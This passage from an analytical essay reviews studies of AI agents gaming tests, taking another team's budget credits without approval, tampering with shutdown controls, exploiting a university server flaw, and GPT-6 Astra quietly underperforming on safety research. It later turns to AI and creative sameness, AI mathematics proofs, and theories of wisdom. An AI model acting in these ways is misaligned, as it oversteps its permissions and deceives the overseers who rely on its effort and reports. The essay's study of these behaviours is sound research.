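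*SpecBench* (2026) instead compared how programs did on tests the agent could see and on hidden tests that combined several features. The gap was wider for longer tasks and for smaller models. This is weaker evidence of cheating than Ghosh's, because an honest programmer will also overlook things that no visible test checks. But the user still ends up with much the same result, a program that meets the stated goal and does less than it appears to.

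### Shortcuts at work

If the instrumental convergence argument applies to present systems, then besides cheating on tests, they should take resources or resist shutdown when this would help them finish a task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) looked for such behaviour in seven simulated office tasks.

In one task, an agent's team was short of budget credits, and the agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down as a result. It could reduce the team's usage and ask for an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other tasks allowed the agent to tamper with the controls that would shut down its machine. Ten models did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took a shortcut like these in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent.

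The results by condition are more informative than the overall rate. The table gives the number of shortcuts in six conditions, calculated from the reported differences. Each condition had 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, honest route open | 4 |
| Forbidden, honest route open, success critical | 4 |
| Rules vague, honest route open | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
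| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, honest route blocked | 37 |

Agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help them. This is good evidence that they took shortcuts because the shortcuts were useful, as we would expect from the convergence argument. They also mostly tried the official route first. When that route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 reduced usage but was still 500 credits short, so it took the credits from another team. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

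Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but the honest route was open in that condition, so they could succeed without the shortcut. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that they weigh the value of success against the rules. A better test would raise the stakes and block the honest route at the same time.

Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are dated. About a fifth of the cases occurred where the rules permitted the shortcut. The study supports a modest version of the second of the three claims Thorstad separated, that agents will pursue power as well as find it useful. It found no sign of coherent planning against users or of attempts to disempower anyone.

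InstrumentalEval, a test that He and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures what language models write rather than what they do. Their paper examines whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The test contains 76 written scenarios in six categories, such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the instrumental rate is the share of responses that score at least 0.5.

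Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the test to an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its later training. Much of that training rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. If rewarding a system for results makes it seek power, the rate should have gone up. It rose from 25.0 percent to a peak of 46.1 percent, then fell to 11.8 percent by the end.

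From start to finish, the average score dropped by about a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.22, while the instrumental rate dropped by more than half. A second judge agreed with the first on 88 percent of responses at the end of training but on only 55 percent at the peak, little better than a coin toss. A larger model from the same family also declined overall; it started at 35.5 percent and ended at 22.4 percent.

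Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training with a mathematics checker does little to reinforce the pursuit of resources or survival. This is plausible, so the result may not carry over to training on long tasks where those things help.

The scenarios may also invite the behaviour they test for. One puts the model in charge of organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and asks it to include any steps that "humans may not immediately notice". A model that suggests a devious plan may just be answering the question. InstrumentalEval can show that a model is able and willing to write such plans, but the office tasks are a better guide to what it would do unprompted.

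### Working around restrictions on real websites

Simulations do not show whether the same thing happens outside them. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude models acting on real websites in ways nobody intended. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

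In the clearest case, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when it hit an error. It found a security flaw in the university's server and exploited it to finish the calculation. On two other occasions, Claude Mythos 5 accessed public data that government bodies normally charge for. These cases fit the idea of narrow goal pursuit well, since the models used the server and the data only to complete their tasks.

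Other cases look more like mistakes. Testers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form but stop before the final submission, and it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic thought the model had been making up sample content and had not meant to deceive anyone.

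Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police had marked the tip as spam, but called the two months it took Anthropic to find and report it "unacceptable". The report shows that such behaviour happens outside simulations, but it describes incidents without giving a rate, so nobody can use it to compare Claude with other models or to tell whether the problem is growing.

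In three earlier and more serious incidents, which Anthropic reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames the test setup, along with two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, as the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet "in pursuit of the narrow goal" of solving the test.

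### Can training make the score the goal?

Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed. Developers train models on thousands of practice tasks, and a model that can earn the reward by cheating may learn to cheat. In April 2026 the company stopped changing its practice tasks for about a month while it checked them. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults ranging from having loopholes to not working at all.

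Its researchers then trained a large model on 80 sets of real practice tasks that they knew had loopholes. The model developed a strong drive for high scores. In simulated security tests it escaped its enclosure and attacked other systems, and it was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training behaved far better in the security tests, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

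This helps fill one gap in Dung's argument, which is that a system rewarded for points may not want them. The model kept seeking high scores in new situations and accepted considerable harm to get them, roughly as a system that wanted points would. This is the closest present evidence to the paperclip machine.

It is uncertain how typical the model is. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a post by the researchers, calls it "a plausible proxy" for what real training might have produced without the company's precautions. But the researchers chose all 80 sets for their loopholes, and a careless developer's tasks would presumably include many sound ones. The experiment shows that training can make a model broadly seek high scores, but it doesn't show how many loopholes that takes.

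### The hot mess

The studies discussed so far looked for a particular kind of misbehaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead examined how consistent models' ordinary errors are. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction every time, whereas a "hot mess" goes wrong in a different way each time and its behaviour doesn't serve any goal.

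They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Bathroom scales that always read three kilograms too heavy have bias, and scales that give a new reading each time you step on them have variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

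error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. The table gives invented figures.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Stronger model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Stronger model, averaging three answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

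The stronger model has less bias and less variance, yet a larger share of its error is incoherent because its bias has fallen further than its variance. A rise in error-incoherence therefore does not mean that a model has become more erratic. Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with up to 32 answers at a time. Averaging is rarely possible when a system acts in the world, because actions such as sending an email cannot be repeated and their results averaged.

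For multiple-choice questions they used a related formula that compares probabilities. If y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the options on one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average of f over all attempts, then

error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f)

where D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term plays the part of bias² and the second the part of variance. Other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

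The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All are now well behind the best systems.

The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because hard questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than usual for that question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

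Even so, long reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence and not its cause, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones on both easy questions and the hardest ones. Their errors were less incoherent on the easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy.

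Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a curved surface by taking repeated steps downhill. Each model saw examples of positions with the correct next step, and then had to make its own way down. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to do so consistently. However, the models trained only on steps that a perfect optimiser would take, so they never practised recovering from their own mistakes. A system rewarded for reaching the lowest point might learn to correct itself.

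The study also reports a survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by how incoherent they seemed. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as more incoherent too. This may be because more intelligent agents do more things, so it is harder for an onlooker to see what all those things are for.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI's failures at complex work are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

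### What the measure misses

Error-incoherence tells us less about goals than the name suggests. In the software tasks, a program either passes a given test or fails it. If a model passes in a fraction p of its attempts, then bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single test, the incoherence score is just the pass rate. An archer who hits the target three times in four would score 0.75, although she aims at the same target with every arrow. An incoherent failure is one that the model would often avoid on another try. That is useful to know, but a system with a fixed and harmful goal could also succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

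The software tasks also count any program that passes the tests as a success, so the study would have recorded no error if a model had cheated as Sonnet 5.5 did. Hägele and colleagues believed that their tasks had no serious flaws of this kind, but warned that results could be very different where the objective itself is wrong.

They explain this by dividing bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. More capable models should have a smaller first gap and less variance, but greater capability does not correct a badly chosen reward. Suppose a bad reward contributes a fixed 0.04 to the error and everything else contributes 0.16. The bad reward then causes a fifth of the error. If better training cuts everything else to 0.01, the bad reward causes four fifths.

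The hot mess study therefore doesn't rebut the worry about narrow goals. It used tasks with good measures, where pursuing the measure narrowly is harmless, and found that the remaining errors were often erratic. When Ghosh tested Sonnet on tasks with bad measures, Sonnet cheated in the same way every time.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models each played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, remembering earlier games, in a setting where they could find the hidden solution. Three of them cheated. They often took several games to discover the trick, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Since they could look back at their earlier games, they may just have been repeating what had worked, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the results show that a model that behaves erratically early in a task can become single-minded later.

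### Several values at once

Neither picture allows for a system that cares about more than one thing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that the larger the model, the better its choices fitted a utility function. If a larger model preferred A to B and B to C, it usually preferred A to C. Some of the models' preferences were disturbing, and in some cases a model valued itself above human beings.

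A model can fit a utility function well without having one narrow goal, because the function can combine any number of values, as the hospital board's did when it weighed grave cases against mild ones. A good fit requires the model to trade those values off in a stable way. This stability can be reconciled with the incoherence found in the hot mess study, because models were least incoherent when they reasoned briefly, and choosing between two outcomes takes very little reasoning.

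A bigger problem is that the method forces a choice. People with no opinion about two outcomes will still pick one if they have to, and may pick the other if the wording changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express in surveys varied a good deal with the format of the question. Choosing an outcome in a survey also doesn't show that a model would act to bring it about. Like InstrumentalEval, the study examined what models say, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

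OpenAI found signs of conflicting values in GPT-6 Astra's behavior. Its researchers noticed that the model was doing poor work on some safety research, and published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* in November 2026. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when a coding task looked like safety research, and about 16 percent when a matching one looked like research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference between the two. thezvi quotes the study at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

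The design was good. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains that the two versions of each task had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation. A model aiming only to finish the task would have done equally well on both, and random error would have affected both alike.

The gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points when the researchers excluded every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. The obvious explanation is that Astra wanted to be helpful but was uneasy about some of the work and quietly did less of it. A cautious model might well hesitate over some of the research, such as training other models to escape monitoring. But the doubts may not have caused the poor work, since some other feature of those attempts could have produced both.

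People who read the study disagreed about how bad this was. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon thought the model was uncomfortable, not malicious. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that a well-behaved model would have told the user it did not want to help. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

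Training may also explain part of the gap, alongside any conflict of values. The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew as training continued. IT之家 reports that, in certain tests, one of the automatic graders used in training scored quiet withholding above both open refusal and full effort. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was responsible. If it was, the apparent scruple would partly be another case of a model learning to do whatever scored well.

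OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank suggests that a machine with several values should be less dangerous than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Astra's doubts, if that is what they were, kept it from completing tasks regardless of the consequences. But a model that quietly withholds effort could also lead researchers to conclude that a method had failed when the model had not really tried it. A conscientious assistant with the same doubts would have raised them before starting work.

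## Does AI-assisted work become shallow or uniform?

An AI system that never cheated or held back could still make people's work worse if millions of them relied on it for the same things. Critics who call AI-assisted work banal may mean that it all looks alike, that it is bad, or that the people who produce it no longer understand it. Each of these can be true without the others. A thousand grooms could each give an excellent speech with the same joke in it, a student can hand in a faultless essay she can't explain, and a terrible poem can be original. Researchers have studied sameness most because it is the easiest of the three to measure.

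### Fifty answers to the same question

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests people had made to a chatbot, such as asking for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were. Two texts that mean nearly the same thing score close to 1, and pairs of answers picked at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

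When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both belong to the Qwen family, so the match is less surprising, but models from DeepSeek and OpenAI also shared whole phrases.

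Two answers to the same question will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions, whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, so a high score often reflects a shared subject and style. But the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two or three times as often, so shared subject and style don't explain all of the similarity.

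Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a newer set of 750 answers from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5 percent. In answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 other models, the river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

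Neither team asked people for a metaphor, so we can't tell how much less varied the models' answers are than people's. Marcus Aurelius compared time to a river in the second century, and plenty of schoolchildren would probably do the same, though it would be a little surprising if four in five did.

The cause is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the models may share training data or have learned from each other's output. Schaeffer and colleagues found that simply changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Few users will ask for variety, though, because someone who wants a motto needs only one and has no reason to care that a stranger received the same one.

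### Better stories, less variety

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found this conflict between individual and collective interests in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. About 600 other people rated the stories.

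Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might want the story, than stories written without AI ideas. Writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also about a tenth more similar to each other, so readers as a group got less variety.

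Because Doshi and Hauser assigned the help at random, they could show that it caused the similarity. But no group received ideas from a human author, so they could not show that the effect was specific to AI. Suggestions from any single source, given to hundreds of writers, should make their stories more similar.

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Barrett Anderson, Jash Shah and Max Kreminski, 2024) reports a smaller experiment that helps separate the two explanations. Its 36 participants looked for ideas both with ChatGPT and with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice. Although everyone used the same deck, ideas varied more from person to person with the cards than with ChatGPT. Apparently, a vague hint leaves people more to work out for themselves than a finished suggestion does.

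In contrast, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* that heavy exposure to AI ideas increased the variety of what people proposed, without making individual ideas more creative. More than 800 people proposed ideas after seeing examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both, and their ideas became examples for later participants.

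The difference may lie in how people encountered the AI's suggestions. Doshi and Hauser's writers could build a whole story on an AI plot, whereas Ashkinaze's participants saw AI ideas added to a list and then had to contribute their own. This is a guess, and all three experiments used models that are now old. But their results rule out the claim that contact with AI always makes people's ideas more alike.

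### Narrower science

Scientists face a similar conflict. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other's follow-up work 22 percent less.

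These are correlations, and ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner, which would explain some of their extra papers and citations. AI may have narrowed research by drawing scientists towards topics with plenty of data, or scientists already working on those crowded topics may have found the tools most useful. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, so the results may not carry over to language models that write papers.

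A narrower range of topics is not always worse. If thousands of biologists drop their projects to work on a new virus, science becomes more uniform for a good reason. To show that science had become shallower, we would need evidence that the neglected topics were worth more than the popular ones, and measuring the distance between topics can't provide that.

### The year of the proofs

Mathematics is a better test of whether understanding suffers, because mathematicians can agree that a result is correct and important but still complain that nobody has learned anything from it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations that describe moving fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands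 of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reported that the proof ran to 166 pages, with little of the explanation that mathematicians usually give.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). *A Severe Misalignment* accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

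Their argument is an example of Goodhart's law. Solving a famous problem used to mark progress because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied those ideas, simplified them and eventually put them in a textbook. A solution was good evidence of insight only because people needed the insight to find it. If a machine supplies the solution directly, it is no longer good evidence that anyone has gained that insight. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another medallist, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest.

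Within a month, on 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 papers solving at least 372 long-standing maths problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that 127 of the solutions came with code that lets a computer check them, and that OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for only ten. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by a public model. The results included a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, which the machine in Minsky's thought experiment turns the planet into computers to solve.

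In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder tried to measure the overall surge in solutions to open math problems. Of the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most, 32 were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, AI's results were proofs at least as often as human results were. Counterexamples, which can sometimes settle a question without explaining much, made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

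These results are not trivial, though the motives behind them were partly commercial. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how AI companies used hard mathematics as marketing, and reports that OpenAI tackled the Millennium Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved one. Impressing customers is a fairly shallow reason to study fluids, but the work produced an answer that mathematicians had sought for generations.

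### Is understanding the real goal?

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group, which includes him, that they had the wrong temperament.

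For such people, AI removes the activity they loved, regardless of its effect on understanding. Eno had the same complaint about making art with AI. Gowers has felt this himself, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Twice, a model solved on its first attempt a problem he had already spent considerable time on, and he did not enjoy it.

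Gowers also tells a story that supports the other side. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 1, 7, 19 and 37. Those numbers differ by 6, 12 and 18, which in turn differ by 6 and 6. He noticed that repeated differences of nth powers always reach a constant, equal to n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He failed to prove the theorem, but later understood polynomials much better than he would have without the attempt.

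The medallists could use this story to show that the struggle matters more than the answer. But Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, which did Gowers no harm because he hadn't heard about it. Children can still learn from solved problems. A doctoral student has a harder time because she needs a new result to get a job, and if a machine publishes hers first, she can hardly avoid hearing about it.

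If that is the difficulty, university hiring is partly to blame. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but notes that departments have always counted papers and citations. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that proofs were always a residue of mathematical work, and that the field's economics wrongly treated them as its product long before anyone trained a model. Mathematics was already open to what C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. When only people could write proofs, counting them did limited damage because someone had to understand each one.

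Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the boldest reply in the same collection. He thinks understanding is "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He sees a computer-checked proof as one more reliable tool.

How much this answers the medallists depends on how valuable a true result is without understanding. An engineer could use a faster method of multiplying matrices without following the proof that it works, so the result is valuable to her on its own, and understanding it is a bonus. Many famous conjectures have no such use. Mathematicians cared about them mostly for the ideas they expected to find while working on them, so a true answer that nobody understands is worth rather little. OpenAI's results include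 both kinds, so neither Timothy Nguyen nor the medallists can be right about all of them.

### What people have learned so far

Some AI proofs have clearly taught mathematicians something. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The Decoder reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. Tao says good mathematics leads to more good mathematics, as this result did. It also shows that counterexamples, which critics regard as dead ends, can lead to new results.

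Jared Lichtman, who had earlier proved a well-known conjecture about sets of whole numbers, judged a related proof by GPT-5.4 Pro worthy of "The Book". This is the imaginary volume in which Paul Erdős said God keeps the most beautiful proofs. People can usually learn from an elegant proof.

These are hand-picked successes, and nobody has counted how many of the October papers have led to anything. A count would be too early anyway, since mathematicians expect to spend years working through them. The instructions may also be more responsible than the models for the missing explanations. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes a prompt that told the model to resolve each problem and "present a full solution". A company that wanted understanding could also ask for a short account of the main idea, and reward the model when mathematicians found it helpful.

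OpenAI has moved a little in this direction. It consulted an independent group of nine mathematicians about how to release the October results, and promised to pay for conferences to help people understand them. It has not published the list of problems its agents failed to solve, which would help others see what the methods can and cannot do. OpenAI denies mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's accusation that it copied his approach to Navier–Stokes.

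Some of the harm may be to work on unsolved problems. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* reports that researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers, for fear that AI companies will collect them, and that others publish early to avoid being beaten. Withholding a promising question also hides it from human colleagues. Tao worries most about young mathematicians, who may lose years of work. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes a lecture in which he called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to mathematics.

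### Thin papers and videos

The growing number of papers has forced arXiv, the online archive where many scientists post papers before peer review, to limit submissions. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and that because of AI this limit may no longer hold. From 1 October, arXiv allowed each submitter two papers a month as a temporary measure.

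The Insider reports that arXiv's volunteer moderators see more thin papers on narrow subjects, more work split across several papers, and more dense text from language models. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small share of authors. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, 정 (2026) reports that Eom Sang-il, a mathematician in South Korea, has noticed more papers by people who used AI to find a small counterexample and do not understand the mathematics. Eom finds many of these papers very unpleasant to read.

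This is the clearest evidence of low quality, but it comes from moderators and specialists who see the worst cases. No one has measured whether the typical paper is worse. Submissions to arXiv's section on AI grew more than sixfold in two years, but that may reflect interest in the subject as much as the use of AI to write. The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so a team can divide its submissions among its members.

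Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. She argues that people who work with AI still choose the questions and judge the results, and can now do in days what used to take months. Her own post slightly supports her case. She had Claude organise her complaints and then argued with it over the draft, and the result is clear.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose a rule aimed more directly at understanding. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors may use AI, but they must submit a video in which one of them explains the work. They may submit at most five papers, all public and under their own names. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, about twice as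 many as in either of the two previous years.

A video is a better test than a page count, though an author could read out a script that AI had written. Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* describes Tao's proposal for stronger oral examinations, which are harder to cheat on because an examiner can ask a question that the student has not prepared for. They also take a lot of examiners' time, which arXiv has already run out of.

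### Shallow motives and good results

The last step of the worry was that simple or unreflective ends, pursued with powerful technology, will bring shallow or harmful outcomes. Mathematics is evidence against any strong version of this claim, because it shows that pursuing a demanding enough goal for poor reasons can still produce excellent work. The companies chose a measurable target, partly for publicity, and pursued it about as hard as anyone ever has. They got hundreds of results that mathematicians had wanted for years.

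A weaker version of the worry remains plausible, in which a good result comes at the expense of something valuable that used to accompany it. The evidence for sameness fits this version reasonably well. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers with AI help produced better stories, but the collection was somewhat less varied. A loss of understanding in mathematics would be much more serious, but the evidence for it is mostly testimony from people who know the field well and also have careers at stake. Researchers could test for it by checking whether later work reuses ideas from AI proofs as often as ideas from human proofs of similar importance, and whether people who publish AI proofs can explain them a year later.

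Whether the harm lasts depends on how quickly institutions adapt, which Haldane and Russell disagreed about. Mathematicians have acted quickly by academic standards. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June, before the largest results appeared, and the medallists responded to the Navier–Stokes proof in three days. But most of the new rules limit how many papers people submit. Universities would have to change whom they hire and promote before a young mathematician could safely spend three years understanding a proof that a machine found in three hours.

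## What wisdom would add, and attempts to build it into AI

A university that stopped counting papers would still have to decide which work is worth three years of a young mathematician's time. That decision takes wisdom, which Russell described mainly as a sense of proportion. His description is fair but too general to help a teacher or an engineer much. Philosophers and psychologists have offered more detailed accounts, and AI researchers have begun to borrow from them.

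### Aristotle and Maxwell

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. He thought cleverness praiseworthy when the goal is good and mere villainy when it is bad. A practically wise person is clever but also has a good character, which makes her pursue the right goals.

A wise person also knows what to do in particular cases. Aristotle argued that someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do a patient more good than someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest but not which meats are light. He thought young people can be excellent at geometry without being practically wise because practical wisdom requires familiarity with many particular cases, which comes only from experience.

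On this account, a decent upbringing and long experience lead a person to the right action on a given occasion. The account is weakest in its reliance on upbringing. Aristotle held that nobody is fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without being good, so someone who picked up bad aims as a child has little chance of noticing, particularly if his neighbours share them. Aristotle himself had plenty of experience and thought hard about how to live, yet he defended slavery.

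Hume could accept most of this by treating a good character as a set of calm passions. He would deny only that a well-brought-up person has discovered a truth about what is worth wanting.

In *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (1984), the British philosopher Nicholas Maxwell defined wisdom as the capacity to realise what is of value in life, for oneself and others, where "realise" means both to recognise and to bring about. He thinks universities break elementary rules of problem-solving by trying to acquire knowledge first and apply it to human problems afterwards. The rules are to state the problem and try to improve the statement, propose and criticise solutions, break a hard problem into smaller ones, and keep work on the smaller ones connected to the original. According to Maxwell, academics are very good at breaking problems up but neglect the other rules when they work on problems of living,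 such as poverty or war.

Maxwell wants inquiry to start from problems of living and to produce proposals for action, along with the knowledge those proposals require. Some very useful research has worked this way. The plant breeders who helped raise the food supply after 1950, for example, were trying to prevent hunger. But they did this without the university reform Maxwell wants, so it is unclear how much reform is necessary.

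Maxwell's proposal could fail because nobody knows in advance what knowledge a problem will require. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages. Maxwell allows for this by counting curiosity and understanding among the things of value in life, but a funding committee could then defend almost any project it already liked as a contribution to wisdom.

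### What psychologists measure

Psychologists who study wisdom met in Toronto in July 2019 to agree on what wisdom is. Igor Grossmann and colleagues presented the result, the common wisdom model, in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). The model treats wisdom as metacognition on a moral foundation. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that one knows too little to decide. *The Missing Links* (2020), a commentary on the model, lists its components as balancing viewpoints, being humble about one's knowledge, adapting to context and taking multiple perspectives.

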